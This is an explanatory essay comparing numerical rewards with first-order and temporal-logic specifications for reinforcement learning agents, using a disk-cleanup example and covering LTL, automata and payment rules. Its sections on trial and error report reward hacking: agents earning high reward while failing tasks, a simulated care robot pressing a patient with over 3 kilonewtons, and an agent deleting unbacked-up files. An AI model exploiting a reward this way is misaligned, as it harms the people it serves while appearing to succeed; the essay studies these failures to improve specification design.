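# Specifying what learning agents should do in first-order logic instead of numerical rewards

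## Background: learning agents, numerical rewards and first-order formulas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and observing what follows. The agent's designers usually state the task as a number, the reward, which the agent receives after each action and learns to maximise over time. Engineers who verify hardware and software instead write what a system must do and must never do as logical formulas. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to use such formulas to specify what learning agents should do, but they disagree about what role the formulas should play. In what follows, a specification is any formal statement of what an agent should achieve or avoid, whether a reward or a formula.

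*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software agent told to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds, but its owner finds that it deleted irreplaceable files without copying them to tape. The owner also wanted the agent not to delete any file without a backup, but didn't say so. To add numbers to the example, suppose the disk is 95% full and the agent may act on three files: a thesis (8% of the disk, no backup), a log (3%, backed up) and a video (4%, backed up). At each step the agent can back up one file, delete one file, or wait.

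### The agent and its reward

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, where $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the disk example, a state records which files are on the disk and which have backups. If the tape drive fails one time in twenty, trying to back up the thesis leads to a state in which the thesis has a backup with probability 0.95 and leaves the state unchanged with probability 0.05.

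"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, treats this as a restriction on the state, which must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A state that listed the files but left out the backups would not meet this restriction, because the contents of the tape depend on the agent's earlier actions.

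A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It maps each state to a probability for each action. One example is "While the disk is at 90% or more, delete the largest file", which is a bad policy because it deletes the thesis first.

A Markovian reward is a number that depends only on the latest state, action and next state. The textbook's example is a robot that collects empty cans. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. By choosing these numbers, the designer has decided that one rescue cancels out the reward for three cans.

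What the agent maximises is the expected value of the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$ the agent cares only about the next reward, and the closer $\gamma$ comes to 1 the more farsighted the agent is. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end: a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Sutton and Barto give the name "reward hypothesis" to the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of such a signal. (Some tasks do not fit a Markovian reward over the original states, a matter for later.)

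The disk task fits easily enough. Pay 10 when disk use drops below 90%, at which point the run ends, and charge a penalty $w$ for deleting a file that has no backup:

$$r(s,a,s') = 10\cdot[\text{disk use is below 90\% in } s'] \;-\; w\cdot[a \text{ deletes a file with no backup in } s]$$

A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the tape drive works. Deleting the thesis immediately brings the disk to 87% and gives a return of $10 - w$. Deleting the log and then the video brings the disk to 88% one step later and gives a return of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Backing up the thesis and then deleting it also gives 9. The best policy therefore destroys the thesis when $w = 0.5$ but not when $w = 5$.

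How large $w$ has to be depends on how long the safe route is. If the thesis were the only file the agent could touch, and the tape drive needed seven steps to copy it, the safe route would return $10 \times 0.9^7 \approx 4.8$. Deleting the thesis unsaved would return 5, so the agent would prefer to delete it. In this toy case, any $w$ of 10 or more prevents this, because destroying the thesis can then never return more than zero. But the designer has to calculate this threshold, and recalculate it when the reward of 10 changes.

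### Objects, predicates and quantifiers

First-order logic is a formal language for talking about objects. Constants name particular objects (`thesis`), and variables such as $f$ stand for any object. Predicates are properties or relations that are true or false of given objects: `backed_up(f)` takes one object, `copy_of(g, f)` takes two, and `disk_low`, which takes none, is simply true or false. The usual connectives (not ¬, and ∧, or ∨, if-then →) join these into larger formulas, and two quantifiers, ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"), range over the objects. The owner's unspoken rule, at a single moment, is

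$$\forall f\,(\textit{deleting}(f) \rightarrow \textit{backed\_up}(f))$$

or: for every file $f$, if the agent is deleting $f$, then $f$ has a backup.

A formula is true or false only relative to a structure, which specifies what its symbols refer to. MIT's lecture slides *First-order Logic Intro* (2023) give the standard definition of a structure as a pair $(U, I)$, where $U$ is the set of objects and the interpretation $I$ assigns to each one-place predicate the set of objects it is true of, to each two-place predicate a set of pairs, and so on. A formula ∀$x$ α is true in the structure if α holds for every object in $U$, and a formula ∃$x$ α is true if α holds for at least one.

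When the agent is deleting the log, $U$ contains the three files, `deleting` is true of the log alone, and `backed_up` is true of the log and the video. The rule holds because the log has a backup and the other two files satisfy the if-then trivially, since the agent is not deleting them. If the agent were deleting the thesis, which has no backup, the thesis would be a counterexample and the rule would be false.

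Replacing the variables in a formula with particular objects gives its ground instances. The rule here has three, the first being `deleting(thesis) → backed_up(thesis)`. With a fixed, finite list of objects, "for all" is shorthand for every ground instance joined by "and" (and "there exists" for every instance joined by "or"). The MIT slides recommend using this expansion as a low-effort way to look for bugs. One picks a universe of $k$ objects, expands the quantifiers, and has a program search for truth values that produce a violation. The slides warn that finding no violation with $k$ objects does not rule one out in a larger universe. Likewise, the three ground instances do not cover a file that the owner creates tomorrow, although the quantified rule does.

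### Formulas about a whole run

"Never delete" and "bring disk use below 90%" concern more than one moment, so the language also needs a way to talk about time. A trace is the sequence of states or events that a run of the agent produces. For logical purposes it is enough to record which predicates are true at each step. If the agent backs up the thesis and then deletes it, the trace has three steps:

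- Step 0: the log and the video have backups; the agent is copying the thesis.
- Step 1: all three files have backups; the agent is deleting the thesis.
- Step 2: all three files have backups; disk use is below 90%.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for specifying programs, adds operators for stating when a formula holds along such a trace.

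| Formula | True at a step when | On the trace above, at step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | φ is true at the following step | `X deleting(thesis)` is false at step 1 and true at step 0 |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ is true now or at some later step | `F disk_low` is true |
| G φ ("always") | φ is true now and at every later step | `G disk_low` is false |
| ψ U φ ("until") | φ is true now or later, and ψ at every step before that | `¬deleting(thesis) U backed_up(thesis)` is true |

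"Until" is stronger here than in everyday use, because it requires φ to come true eventually. If the agent leaves the thesis alone forever but never copies it, the last formula in the table is false, even though nothing bad has happened. The other two long-range operators are abbreviations, with F φ standing for "true U φ" and G φ for "not F not φ".

Operators can be nested to specify more complex tasks. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, use the formula `F(A ∧ X F(B ∧ X F C)) ∧ G ¬D` for a robot that must visit places A, B and C in that order and never enter D. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar task, patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles, and says that writing a reward for it is difficult and error-prone. Some standard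 tasks need only short formulas. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write balancing a pole on a cart as `G up`, driving a car out of a valley as `F goal`, and swinging up a pendulum and holding it there as `F G up`.

Pnueli's LTL is defined over infinite traces. For tasks that end, there is a version for finite traces, LTLf, which has the same grammar but gives some formulas a different meaning. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi pointed out that `F G φ` and `G F φ` both reduce to "φ is true at the last step" on a finite trace. A pendulum that swings through the upright position just as the trace ends would therefore satisfy `F G up`. Similarly, `G F disk_low` requires disk use to be below 90% infinitely often on an infinite trace, but only at the last step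 on a finite one. The "next" formula `X φ` is false at the last step, whatever φ is, because no next step exists.

### Quantifying over moments and quantifying over files

The temporal operators are quantifiers over moments. At moment $x$, `F disk_low` means that there exists a moment $y$, no earlier than $x$, at which `disk_low` is true. De Giacomo and Vardi translate each operator this way, so every LTLf formula becomes a first-order formula whose objects are the moments of the trace, with the relation "earlier than" between them.

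The translation also works in the other direction, though this is much less obvious. Hans Kamp proved it in a 1968 doctoral thesis, in more than a hundred pages. *A Proof of Kamp's theorem* (Rabinovich, 2014) states the result for first-order logic with "earlier than", equality, and any number of predicates that each apply to a single moment. Every formula about one moment $x$ in this logic has an equivalent in temporal logic with "until" and its mirror image "since", both over the natural numbers and over the real line. "Since" looks into the past, which LTL as defined above cannot do, but Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi showed in 1980 that over the natural numbers "until" is enough for every formula whose truth depends only on the present and future. (Rabinovich's "until" starts looking at the next moment instead of the present one. In discrete time, U and X together can express the same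 thing.) De Giacomo and Vardi give the finite-trace version, which is that LTLf has exactly the expressive power of first-order logic over finite ordered traces.

The equivalence means that the two logics can express the same properties, but some properties need far longer formulas in temporal logic. Rabinovich notes that, for a tower of exponentials of any fixed height, some first-order formulas have no temporal equivalent shorter than that tower applied to their length.

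The phrase "first-order specification" is ambiguous, because by Kamp's theorem propositional LTL, which has no files or other objects in it, is already first-order in its treatment of time. The theorem covers only predicates of a single moment, so "the thesis has a backup" and "the log has a backup" are separate predicates, no more connected to each other than to "it is raining". A rule about all files needs a two-place predicate that takes a file and a moment, which is outside the theorem's logic. A first-order specification therefore adds mostly quantification over objects.

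Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022) define the combined language in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*. A trace becomes a sequence of structures, one for each moment, and propositional LTL is the special case with no variables or object quantifiers. They assume that all moments share one set of objects, the universe. A deleted file therefore stays in the universe, and a file that the owner creates on Thursday was already in it on Monday. If a specification depends on whether a file currently exists, it needs a further predicate such as `on_disk(f)`. The assumption loses no generality, because one can reduce the case of a growing or shrinking universe to the constant one.

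When a formula combines a temporal operator with a quantifier over objects, their order can matter. It makes no difference with "always", so `G ∀f φ(f)` and `∀f G φ(f)` are equivalent, but it does with "eventually". Suppose an agent has a backup tape with room for one file, and it saves the thesis, overwrites it with the log, then overwrites the log with the video. `∀f F backed_up(f)` is true because each file is backed up at some moment, but `F ∀f backed_up(f)` is false because the three files are never all backed up at the same moment. An owner who writes the first formula but means the second could lose two files.

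Objects also make formulas harder to check for contradictions. For LTLf, deciding whether any trace satisfies a given formula is PSPACE-complete. Roughly, the memory required grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, though the time may grow much faster. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) reports that the problem is NP-complete when the traces have a bounded length. For unrestricted first-order formulas, no procedure can decide the question in every case. Some restricted languages fall between these extremes, including one that Artale and colleagues study, which allows only a single variable. The question is decidable for that language, though the memory needed can grow exponentially. The rule about deleting files has just one variable, so it belongs to this decidable language.

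### The disk task as a formula

The owner's whole wish is now one line:

$$\mathsf{F}\,\textit{disk\_low} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\forall f\,(\textit{deleting}(f) \rightarrow \textit{backed\_up}(f))$$

The task can be written as the formula "eventually disk use is below 90%, and always, for all $f$, if the agent is deleting $f$ then $f$ has a backup." The agent satisfies it by deleting the log and the video, or by backing up the thesis before deleting it. It violates the first half if it waits forever and the second half if it deletes the thesis without a backup. The formula contains no weight $w$ or discount factor.

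Each run either satisfies the formula or does not, so the natural score for a policy is the probability that its runs satisfy it. This score can rank policies differently from a discounted return. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a small MDP with two routes to a goal state. The first route reaches the goal in one step with probability one half, and otherwise never reaches it. The second goes through a waiting state, which the agent leaves for the goal with probability ε at each step, so it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. Under the formula "eventually the goal", the first route scores 0.5 and the second scores 1. If the agent instead receives a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the paper's formulas give an expected return of 4.5 for the first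 route and about 4.3 for the second. The first route now ranks higher because discounting reduces the value of rewards that arrive later. Whether this ranking is a mistake depends on whether the designer cares how long the agent takes to reach the goal.

The two halves of the disk formula have equal standing in the conjunction, but they don't matter equally to the owner. If the thesis is the only file the agent can touch and the tape drive is broken, no policy can satisfy the whole formula. Deleting the thesis and leaving it alone both score 0, so an agent that maximises the probability of satisfaction has no reason to prefer either. The owner would prefer the agent to leave the thesis alone and let the disk stay full.

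To express that, a designer has to treat "free as much space as you can" as an objective, to be achieved as well as possible, and the ban on deleting unsaved files as a constraint, which must hold whatever the objective. The constraint first rules out every policy that would delete an unsaved file. The agent then looks for the policy that frees the most space among those that remain. Either the objective or the constraint could be a formula or a number, so a designer could keep the objective as a reward and write only the constraint in logic.

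All of this assumes a way to determine, at each step, whether `disk_low` or `backed_up(thesis)` is true. The MDP supplies only states, which may be raw numbers, sensor readings or directory listings. A labelling function determines which predicates are true in a given state. Yang and colleagues define it as a classifier that maps each state to truth values for the formula's propositions; the agent's run satisfies the formula if the sequence of labels does. Since `deleting(f)` describes what the agent is doing, its label must depend on the action as well as the state. Brozovich and colleagues define their propositions this way. For a quantified formula, the labelling function must supply a whole structure, which specifies which files exist and which of them each predicate is true of.

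In most work a programmer writes the labelling function by hand, and the learning algorithm treats it as a black box. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, argue that this makes errors more likely and the formulas harder to interpret, because part of their meaning is in code outside the formula. They write the predicates themselves as first-order formulas over, for example, real arithmetic, and an SMT solver, a program that decides the truth of formulas over such theories, evaluates them in each state. `disk_low` then becomes "space used is less than 0.9 times capacity" and needs no special code. `backed_up(f)` is harder, because although a solver can compare a file's date with the date of its copy, someone still has to decide whether last month's copy of the thesis counts as a backup.

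Once the owner has a formula and a labelling function to go with it, there are four views on how to use the formula. The first is that it should replace the reward, so that the agent maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The second is that a program should generate a reward from the formula for an ordinary learning algorithm to maximise. The third is that the formula should limit what the agent may do in pursuit of a reward that someone has written separately. The fourth is that engineers should train the agent however they like, then prove that the finished system satisfies the formula.

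## The case for numerical rewards

Under Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, rewards cover "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", so an owner who accepts it doesn't need a logical formula. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) say that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk, among other things.

The title of their paper refers to the bolder hypothesis that perception, language and the other abilities people associate with intelligence emerge when an agent maximises reward in a rich enough environment. This hypothesis concerns how able an agent can become, and it could be true even if the reward poorly expressed what the owner wants. The case for keeping numerical rewards therefore rests on the older hypothesis.

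### When the reward hypothesis holds

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what the hypothesis assumes. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles that assign probabilities to possible histories of what the agent observes and does. They prove that a Markovian reward can reproduce these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

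Completeness requires a person to either prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. The disk owner may be indifferent between losing the log and losing the video, but must be able to compare them. Some philosophers think that virtues such as justice and mercy cannot be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude goals that involve such virtues, along with goals whose values share no common scale.

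Transitivity rules out cycles in the owner's preferences. If the owner would rather lose the log than the video, and the video than the thesis, then they must also prefer losing the log to losing the thesis.

Independence means that a preference between two gambles stays the same when the same third outcome is mixed into both with the same probability. For example, if the owner prefers one plan to another, they must still prefer it when there is a 90% chance that a power cut will stop the agent before it starts either.

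Continuity requires that, at some risk of losing the thesis, the owner is indifferent between a full disk for certain and a gamble in which the agent frees the space but may delete the thesis. In the disk example, the agent receives a reward of 10 for freeing the space and a penalty $w$ for deleting an unsaved file. Without discounting, a plan that frees the space with probability $q$ of losing the thesis has an expected reward of $10 - qw$. Leaving the disk full has a reward of 0, so the owner is indifferent when $q = 10/w$. An owner who would accept a risk of one in a thousand, but no more, should set $w$ to 10,000. An owner who would refuse any risk, however small, violates the axiom, and no finite $w$ describes that owner's preferences.

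These four axioms guarantee a utility $u$, a number for each history such that the owner always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A designer could turn this into a reward by paying the agent the change in utility at each step, but the change might depend on everything that had happened before. For a Markovian reward, the preferences must also satisfy the new axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Together with the other four, it lets the utility break down step by step:

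$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is a single step (an observation and an action), $h$ is everything that follows it, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. Comparing two futures $A$ and $B$ that follow the same step gives

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Under the axiom, a shared first step can weaken or erase the owner's preference between two futures, but never reverse it. Suppose the owner wants copies of the thesis on two different tapes. The owner then prefers tape 2 for the next copy if the last one went to tape 1, and tape 1 if it went to tape 2. This preference violates the axiom if the agent's observations leave out what is on the tapes. Adding the tapes' contents to the observations fixes this case, but *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no Markovian reward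 over the states the designer starts with.

Under the theorem, the reward hypothesis depends on whether people's preferences satisfy the axioms. If the owner's preferences do, a suitable reward exists, and Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that constructs it from those preferences. Psychologists have found many ways in which people's choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues reply that the goals people express are distinct from how they behave in pursuing them. This reply defends the theorem against the psychologists' findings, but it doesn't help much in practice, because a designer can learn someone's goals only from what that person says and chooses.

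### Choosing between imperfect plans

A formula is either true or false of a run, but most goals can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose the tape drive is broken again, and this time none of the three files has a backup. The agent can delete the thesis, delete the log and then the video, or wait forever. As before, every plan has probability 0 of satisfying the formula.

A reward ranks the three plans, but the ranking depends on the numbers chosen. The table gives the returns with $\gamma = 0.9$, first with a penalty of 5 for every unsaved file and then with penalties of 100 for the thesis, 1 for the log and 2 for the video.

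| Plan | Disk formula | Return, same penalty | Return, separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the thesis | false | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 100 = −90 |
| Delete the log, then the video | false | −5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = −0.5 | −1 + 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 6.2 |
| Wait forever | false | 0 | 0 |

With separate penalties, the agent deletes the log and the video, the two files that matter least. With a uniform penalty, it deletes the thesis, because that means deleting only one file. Raising the uniform penalty above 10 makes waiting the best plan, but no uniform penalty makes deleting the log and the video better than deleting the thesis. So the reward always ranks the plans, but the designer has to set a separate penalty for each file to get the right ranking.

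Someone who prefers formulas could add a predicate, `irreplaceable(f)`, and forbid only deleting irreplaceable files without a backup. The second plan would then satisfy the formula. This changes which runs are acceptable, but the formula still can't distinguish between two acceptable runs or between two unacceptable ones.

Scoring a policy by its probability of satisfying the formula doesn't solve this either. Suppose the tape drive works again but is unreliable, and the rule now forbids losing any file. One plan has a 1% chance of losing the thesis, and another has a 2% chance of losing the log. Their probabilities of satisfying the formula are 0.99 and 0.98, so the plan that risks the thesis scores higher. With the separate penalties, the expected losses are 1 and 0.02, which makes risking the log the better choice.

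*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes such a trade-off in training agents that search for information to answer questions. The reward is the score of the answer plus 0.25 times a measure of how much progress the agent made in finding relevant material. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so a perfect answer always earns more than one that scores 0, however good the search was. But an answer that scores 0.6 after a perfect search earns 0.85, more than an answer that scores 0.8 with no search progress. The search bonus also helps when several attempts at a question all get the same answer score. Without it, the agent would have nothing to learn from comparing them, just like an agent whose every run violates its formula.

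### Learning a reward from judgements

People often can't write down what they want but can recognise it. Silver and colleagues argue that human feedback lets a reward capture even goals like these. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulated robot that Christiano and colleagues taught to do backflips in 2017. It is hard to write a reward for a backflip but easy to judge an attempt at one, so Christiano's team trained a separate "reward model" from human judgments to supply the reward.

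The usual method is to show people pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and ask which is better. The reward model gives each step a number, and these add up to totals $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two clips. Training adjusts the model so that the following formula predicts people's choices as well as possible:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

If people choose the first clip nine times out of ten, the best fit makes its total reward about 2.2 higher than the second clip's. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise the model's output. In the disk example, the owner would compare a run that relied on last month's copy of the thesis with one that made a fresh copy. The model would learn from many such choices how much a fresh copy is worth, without the owner having to define what counts as a backup.

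This suits numbers well, because a judgement that one run is somewhat better than another translates directly into a difference between two totals. A true-or-false formula can reflect the judgement only by being true of one run and false of the other. But part of the advantage may simply be that researchers have worked more on learning rewards. Subramani and colleagues note that many existing methods assume a Markovian reward, and they call for methods that can learn other kinds of specification. (Discounted rewards also allow PAC guarantees about learning from a limited number of samples, for reasons that come later.)

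Researchers now also use judgements to choose between rewards that a language model has written. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods of this kind, mostly on simulated robots. The language model writes several candidate rewards as short programs, based on a description of the task and often the simulator's source code. The system trains a policy on each, evaluates the results, keeps the best reward and prompts the language model to improve it. In one round of a method called Eureka, the best of eight rewards for pressing a button produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

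The methods differ in how they judge results. Eureka uses the benchmark's own score, REvolve uses human preferences, and RDA uses a model that can interpret images to rate how far the robot got. According to the paper, rewards written this way typically far outperform those written by people, so designers' difficulty in choosing numbers is now a weaker objection to numerical rewards.

### One number or several

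Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They agree that agents should maximise rewards but think that an agent needs several, one for each objective. One of their arguments is that some good compromises never get the highest weighted sum. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for space and safety. If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced plan always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced plan.

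A single number can still select the balanced plan if the reward at the end of the run is the smaller of the two scores, which is 4 for that plan and 0 for the others. So the argument works against weighted sums but not against single numbers in general. *Using Logical Specifications of Objectives in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Nottingham, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same rule to give formulas degrees of truth. Each objective has a score between 0 and 1, "and" takes the smaller score, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the score from 1. The user can also set a threshold, for example by asking the agent to dust at least half the house and sweep as much as possible.

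This answers the complaint that formulas are all-or-nothing, but only by turning the formula into a number for the agent to maximise. It also loses information, since "and" gives the same result for scores of 0.2 and 0.9 as for scores of 0.2 and 0.3.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no single number can represent a strict order of priority. An owner might rank plans by the risk to the thesis and consider disk space only to break ties, which violates continuity. A defender of rewards can reply that hardly anyone has such preferences. Every operation on a disk carries a tiny risk of corrupting the thesis, so this owner would have to forbid the agent to touch the disk.

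A limit on risk is more realistic, but it also conflicts with the axioms. Suppose the owner allows at most a 1% chance of losing the thesis. A cautious plan frees 3% of the disk at no risk, and a bold plan frees 8% at a 2% risk, so the owner chooses the cautious plan. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the chosen plan is carried out or cancelled. The bold plan now frees 4% on average at a 1% risk, which is within the limit, while the cautious plan frees 1.5%. The owner switches to the bold plan, which violates the independence axiom.

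Bowling and colleagues give similar examples for objectives with constraints, and conclude that such objectives do not always fit their definition of a goal. People who set safety limits often want to cap the total risk, and they may reasonably care more about the cap than about independence. So the owner is not necessarily confused, even though the coin has nothing to do with the merits of either plan.

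Vamplew and colleagues' other arguments are more practical. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can learn policies for many priorities and switch between them when its owner's priorities change. Separate scores also make it easier to find out which trade-off led to an accident. However, several numerical rewards can provide these benefits without logic.

### Trial and error

A reward may exist in theory and still be hard to find. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed the rewards in their papers on self-driving cars. Researchers described the process for eight papers, and in every case they had started with a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably.

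Automating the process doesn't prevent agents from exploiting the reward. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards that two automated methods wrote for 20 tasks with robot hands. With 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of those from a method called URDP, the agent earned a high reward while failing the task. (The paper uses these figures to argue for its own method.)

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents a worse case, from a simulation in which a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy achieved at least 75% of the reward that the benchmark uses to measure success, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. In another benchmark, scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reward for walking and crawling as learned policies did.

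Human judgement isn't a reliable safeguard here, because force is hard to see on video. Two of the paper's authors rated how well robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark scores for simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 for the care tasks. This is a small study, but it suggests a reward fitted to people's judgements of video could miss the same danger. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a way to measure how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences, and warns that the result may be unreliable if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

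A formula would not have prevented the danger either if nobody had thought to mention force. A designer who does think of it can add a penalty to the reward for pressing too hard, but must make the penalty large enough to outweigh whatever the robot gains by scratching harder. With a formula, the designer only has to know how much force is safe.

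## The case for translating formulas into rewards

Someone who accepts the whole case for numerical rewards could still think that people should write formulas instead of numbers. A program would derive a reward from the formula, and an ordinary learning algorithm would maximise that reward.

Jothimurugan and colleagues argue for translating formulas into rewards on the grounds that a hand-written reward both defines what the agent should accomplish and provides hints that help it learn. A designer who raises a bonus to speed up learning may change the task by accident. If a formula defines the task, a program can adjust the hints separately.

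The idea goes back to 1996, when Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove attached rewards to temporal formulas about the past. Their method could reward a robot for bringing coffee only if someone had asked for it. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) developed the approach for finite traces in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*.

### From formula to automaton

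A formula applies to a whole run, but a standard learning algorithm needs a numerical reward after every step. An automaton connects the two by reading the run one step at a time and moving between a finite number of states that track progress towards satisfying or violating the formula.

The owner's formula for the disk task requires disk use to drop below 90% eventually, and forbids deleting any file without a backup. Let `unsafe` stand for `∃f (deleting(f) ∧ ¬backed_up(f))`, which is true whenever the agent breaks the ban. The automaton then needs three states:

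| Current state | If `unsafe` is true | If only `disk_low` is true | If neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet done | go to Violated | go to Done without violation | stay |
| Done without violation | go to Violated | stay | stay |
| Violated | stay | stay | stay |

A trace satisfies the formula if the automaton is in "done without violation" when the trace ends. If the agent copies the thesis and then deletes it, which frees the space, the automaton stays in "not yet done" for two steps and moves to "done without violation" at the third.

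Three states are enough for this automaton, however many files there are. The quantifier ranges over files at a single moment, so the labelling function can check all of them and pass on one truth value.

Brafman and colleagues' general procedure first builds a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same input, and then converts it into a deterministic one, which has exactly one next state for each input. Each stage can increase the size exponentially, so in the worst case the final automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Brafman and colleagues say that the size is manageable in most cases. By contrast, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) say in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* that translation typically produces large automata, which can make the original task hard to recognise.

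### Combining the automaton with the MDP

The next step is to put the automaton's state into the agent's own state. If the MDP is in state $s$ and the automaton is in state $q$, the agent sees the pair $(s, q)$. The MDP over these pairs is called the product. Its transition probabilities are

$$p'\big((s',q') \mid (s,q), a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

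Here $L$ is the labelling function and $\delta$ is the automaton's transition rule. The surroundings behave as before, and the automaton follows along.

With three files, each of which may be on the disk, on the tape, on both or on neither, the disk MDP has 64 states and the product has at most 192. The automaton adds little in this case, because the MDP's state already shows a violation when a file is on neither the disk nor the tape. The automaton matters more for a robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office. If the MDP's state is only the robot's position, it doesn't show whether the robot has already been to the coffee machine. The automaton's state adds this information, which makes the reward Markovian.

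An ordinary algorithm can now take over. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate $\tilde q(s,q,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in each pair. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q(s',q',a')$$

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) notes that algorithms have the same optimality guarantees on the product MDP as on any other MDP. In that paper, a designer supplies both the automata and the labelling function. The function must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states this condition explicitly. If the labels leave out backups, no automaton that reads them can detect the loss of the thesis.

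### When to pay the agent

The automaton determines whether a finished run satisfies the formula, but the program must still determine when to give the reward. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 when the automaton enters "done without violation". The agent deletes the log and the video, receives the reward, and later deletes the unsaved thesis. The automaton then moves to "violated", but the agent keeps its reward, so it gets the same reward whether or not it deletes the thesis.

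A verdict of "done without violation" is provisional. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) distinguishes between a formula being permanently true and being temporarily true, meaning that some continuation of the run would make it false. A ban that must always hold, if not yet violated, is only temporarily true until the run ends.

A common convention avoids the problem by stopping the run. In *RM-VLM* (2026), for example, an episode ends as soon as the automaton reaches its accepting or rejecting state. This works for an agent that shuts down once the disk is below 90%, but not for one that looks after the disk all year.

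To compare other payment rules, consider three runs of ten steps, numbered 0 to 9:

- The prompt run deletes the log and the video, brings disk use below 90% at step 2, and then waits.
- The slow run copies the thesis for six steps, deletes it at step 6, and brings disk use below 90% at step 7.
- The careless run begins like the prompt one but deletes the unsaved thesis at step 6.

Only the careless run violates the formula. Without discounting, the totals are:

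| Payment rule | Prompt | Slow | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on entering "done" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 at the last step if in "done" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 at every step in "done" | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| The same, and −1 at every step in "violated" | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Payment at the last step matches the formula exactly. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that this works for any specification with a fixed horizon of $H$ steps: paying 1 after step $H$ if the run satisfies the formula makes the best policy for the reward the best policy for the formula too. (Without a fixed horizon, some formulas have no faithful translation into a discounted reward, as a later section explains.)

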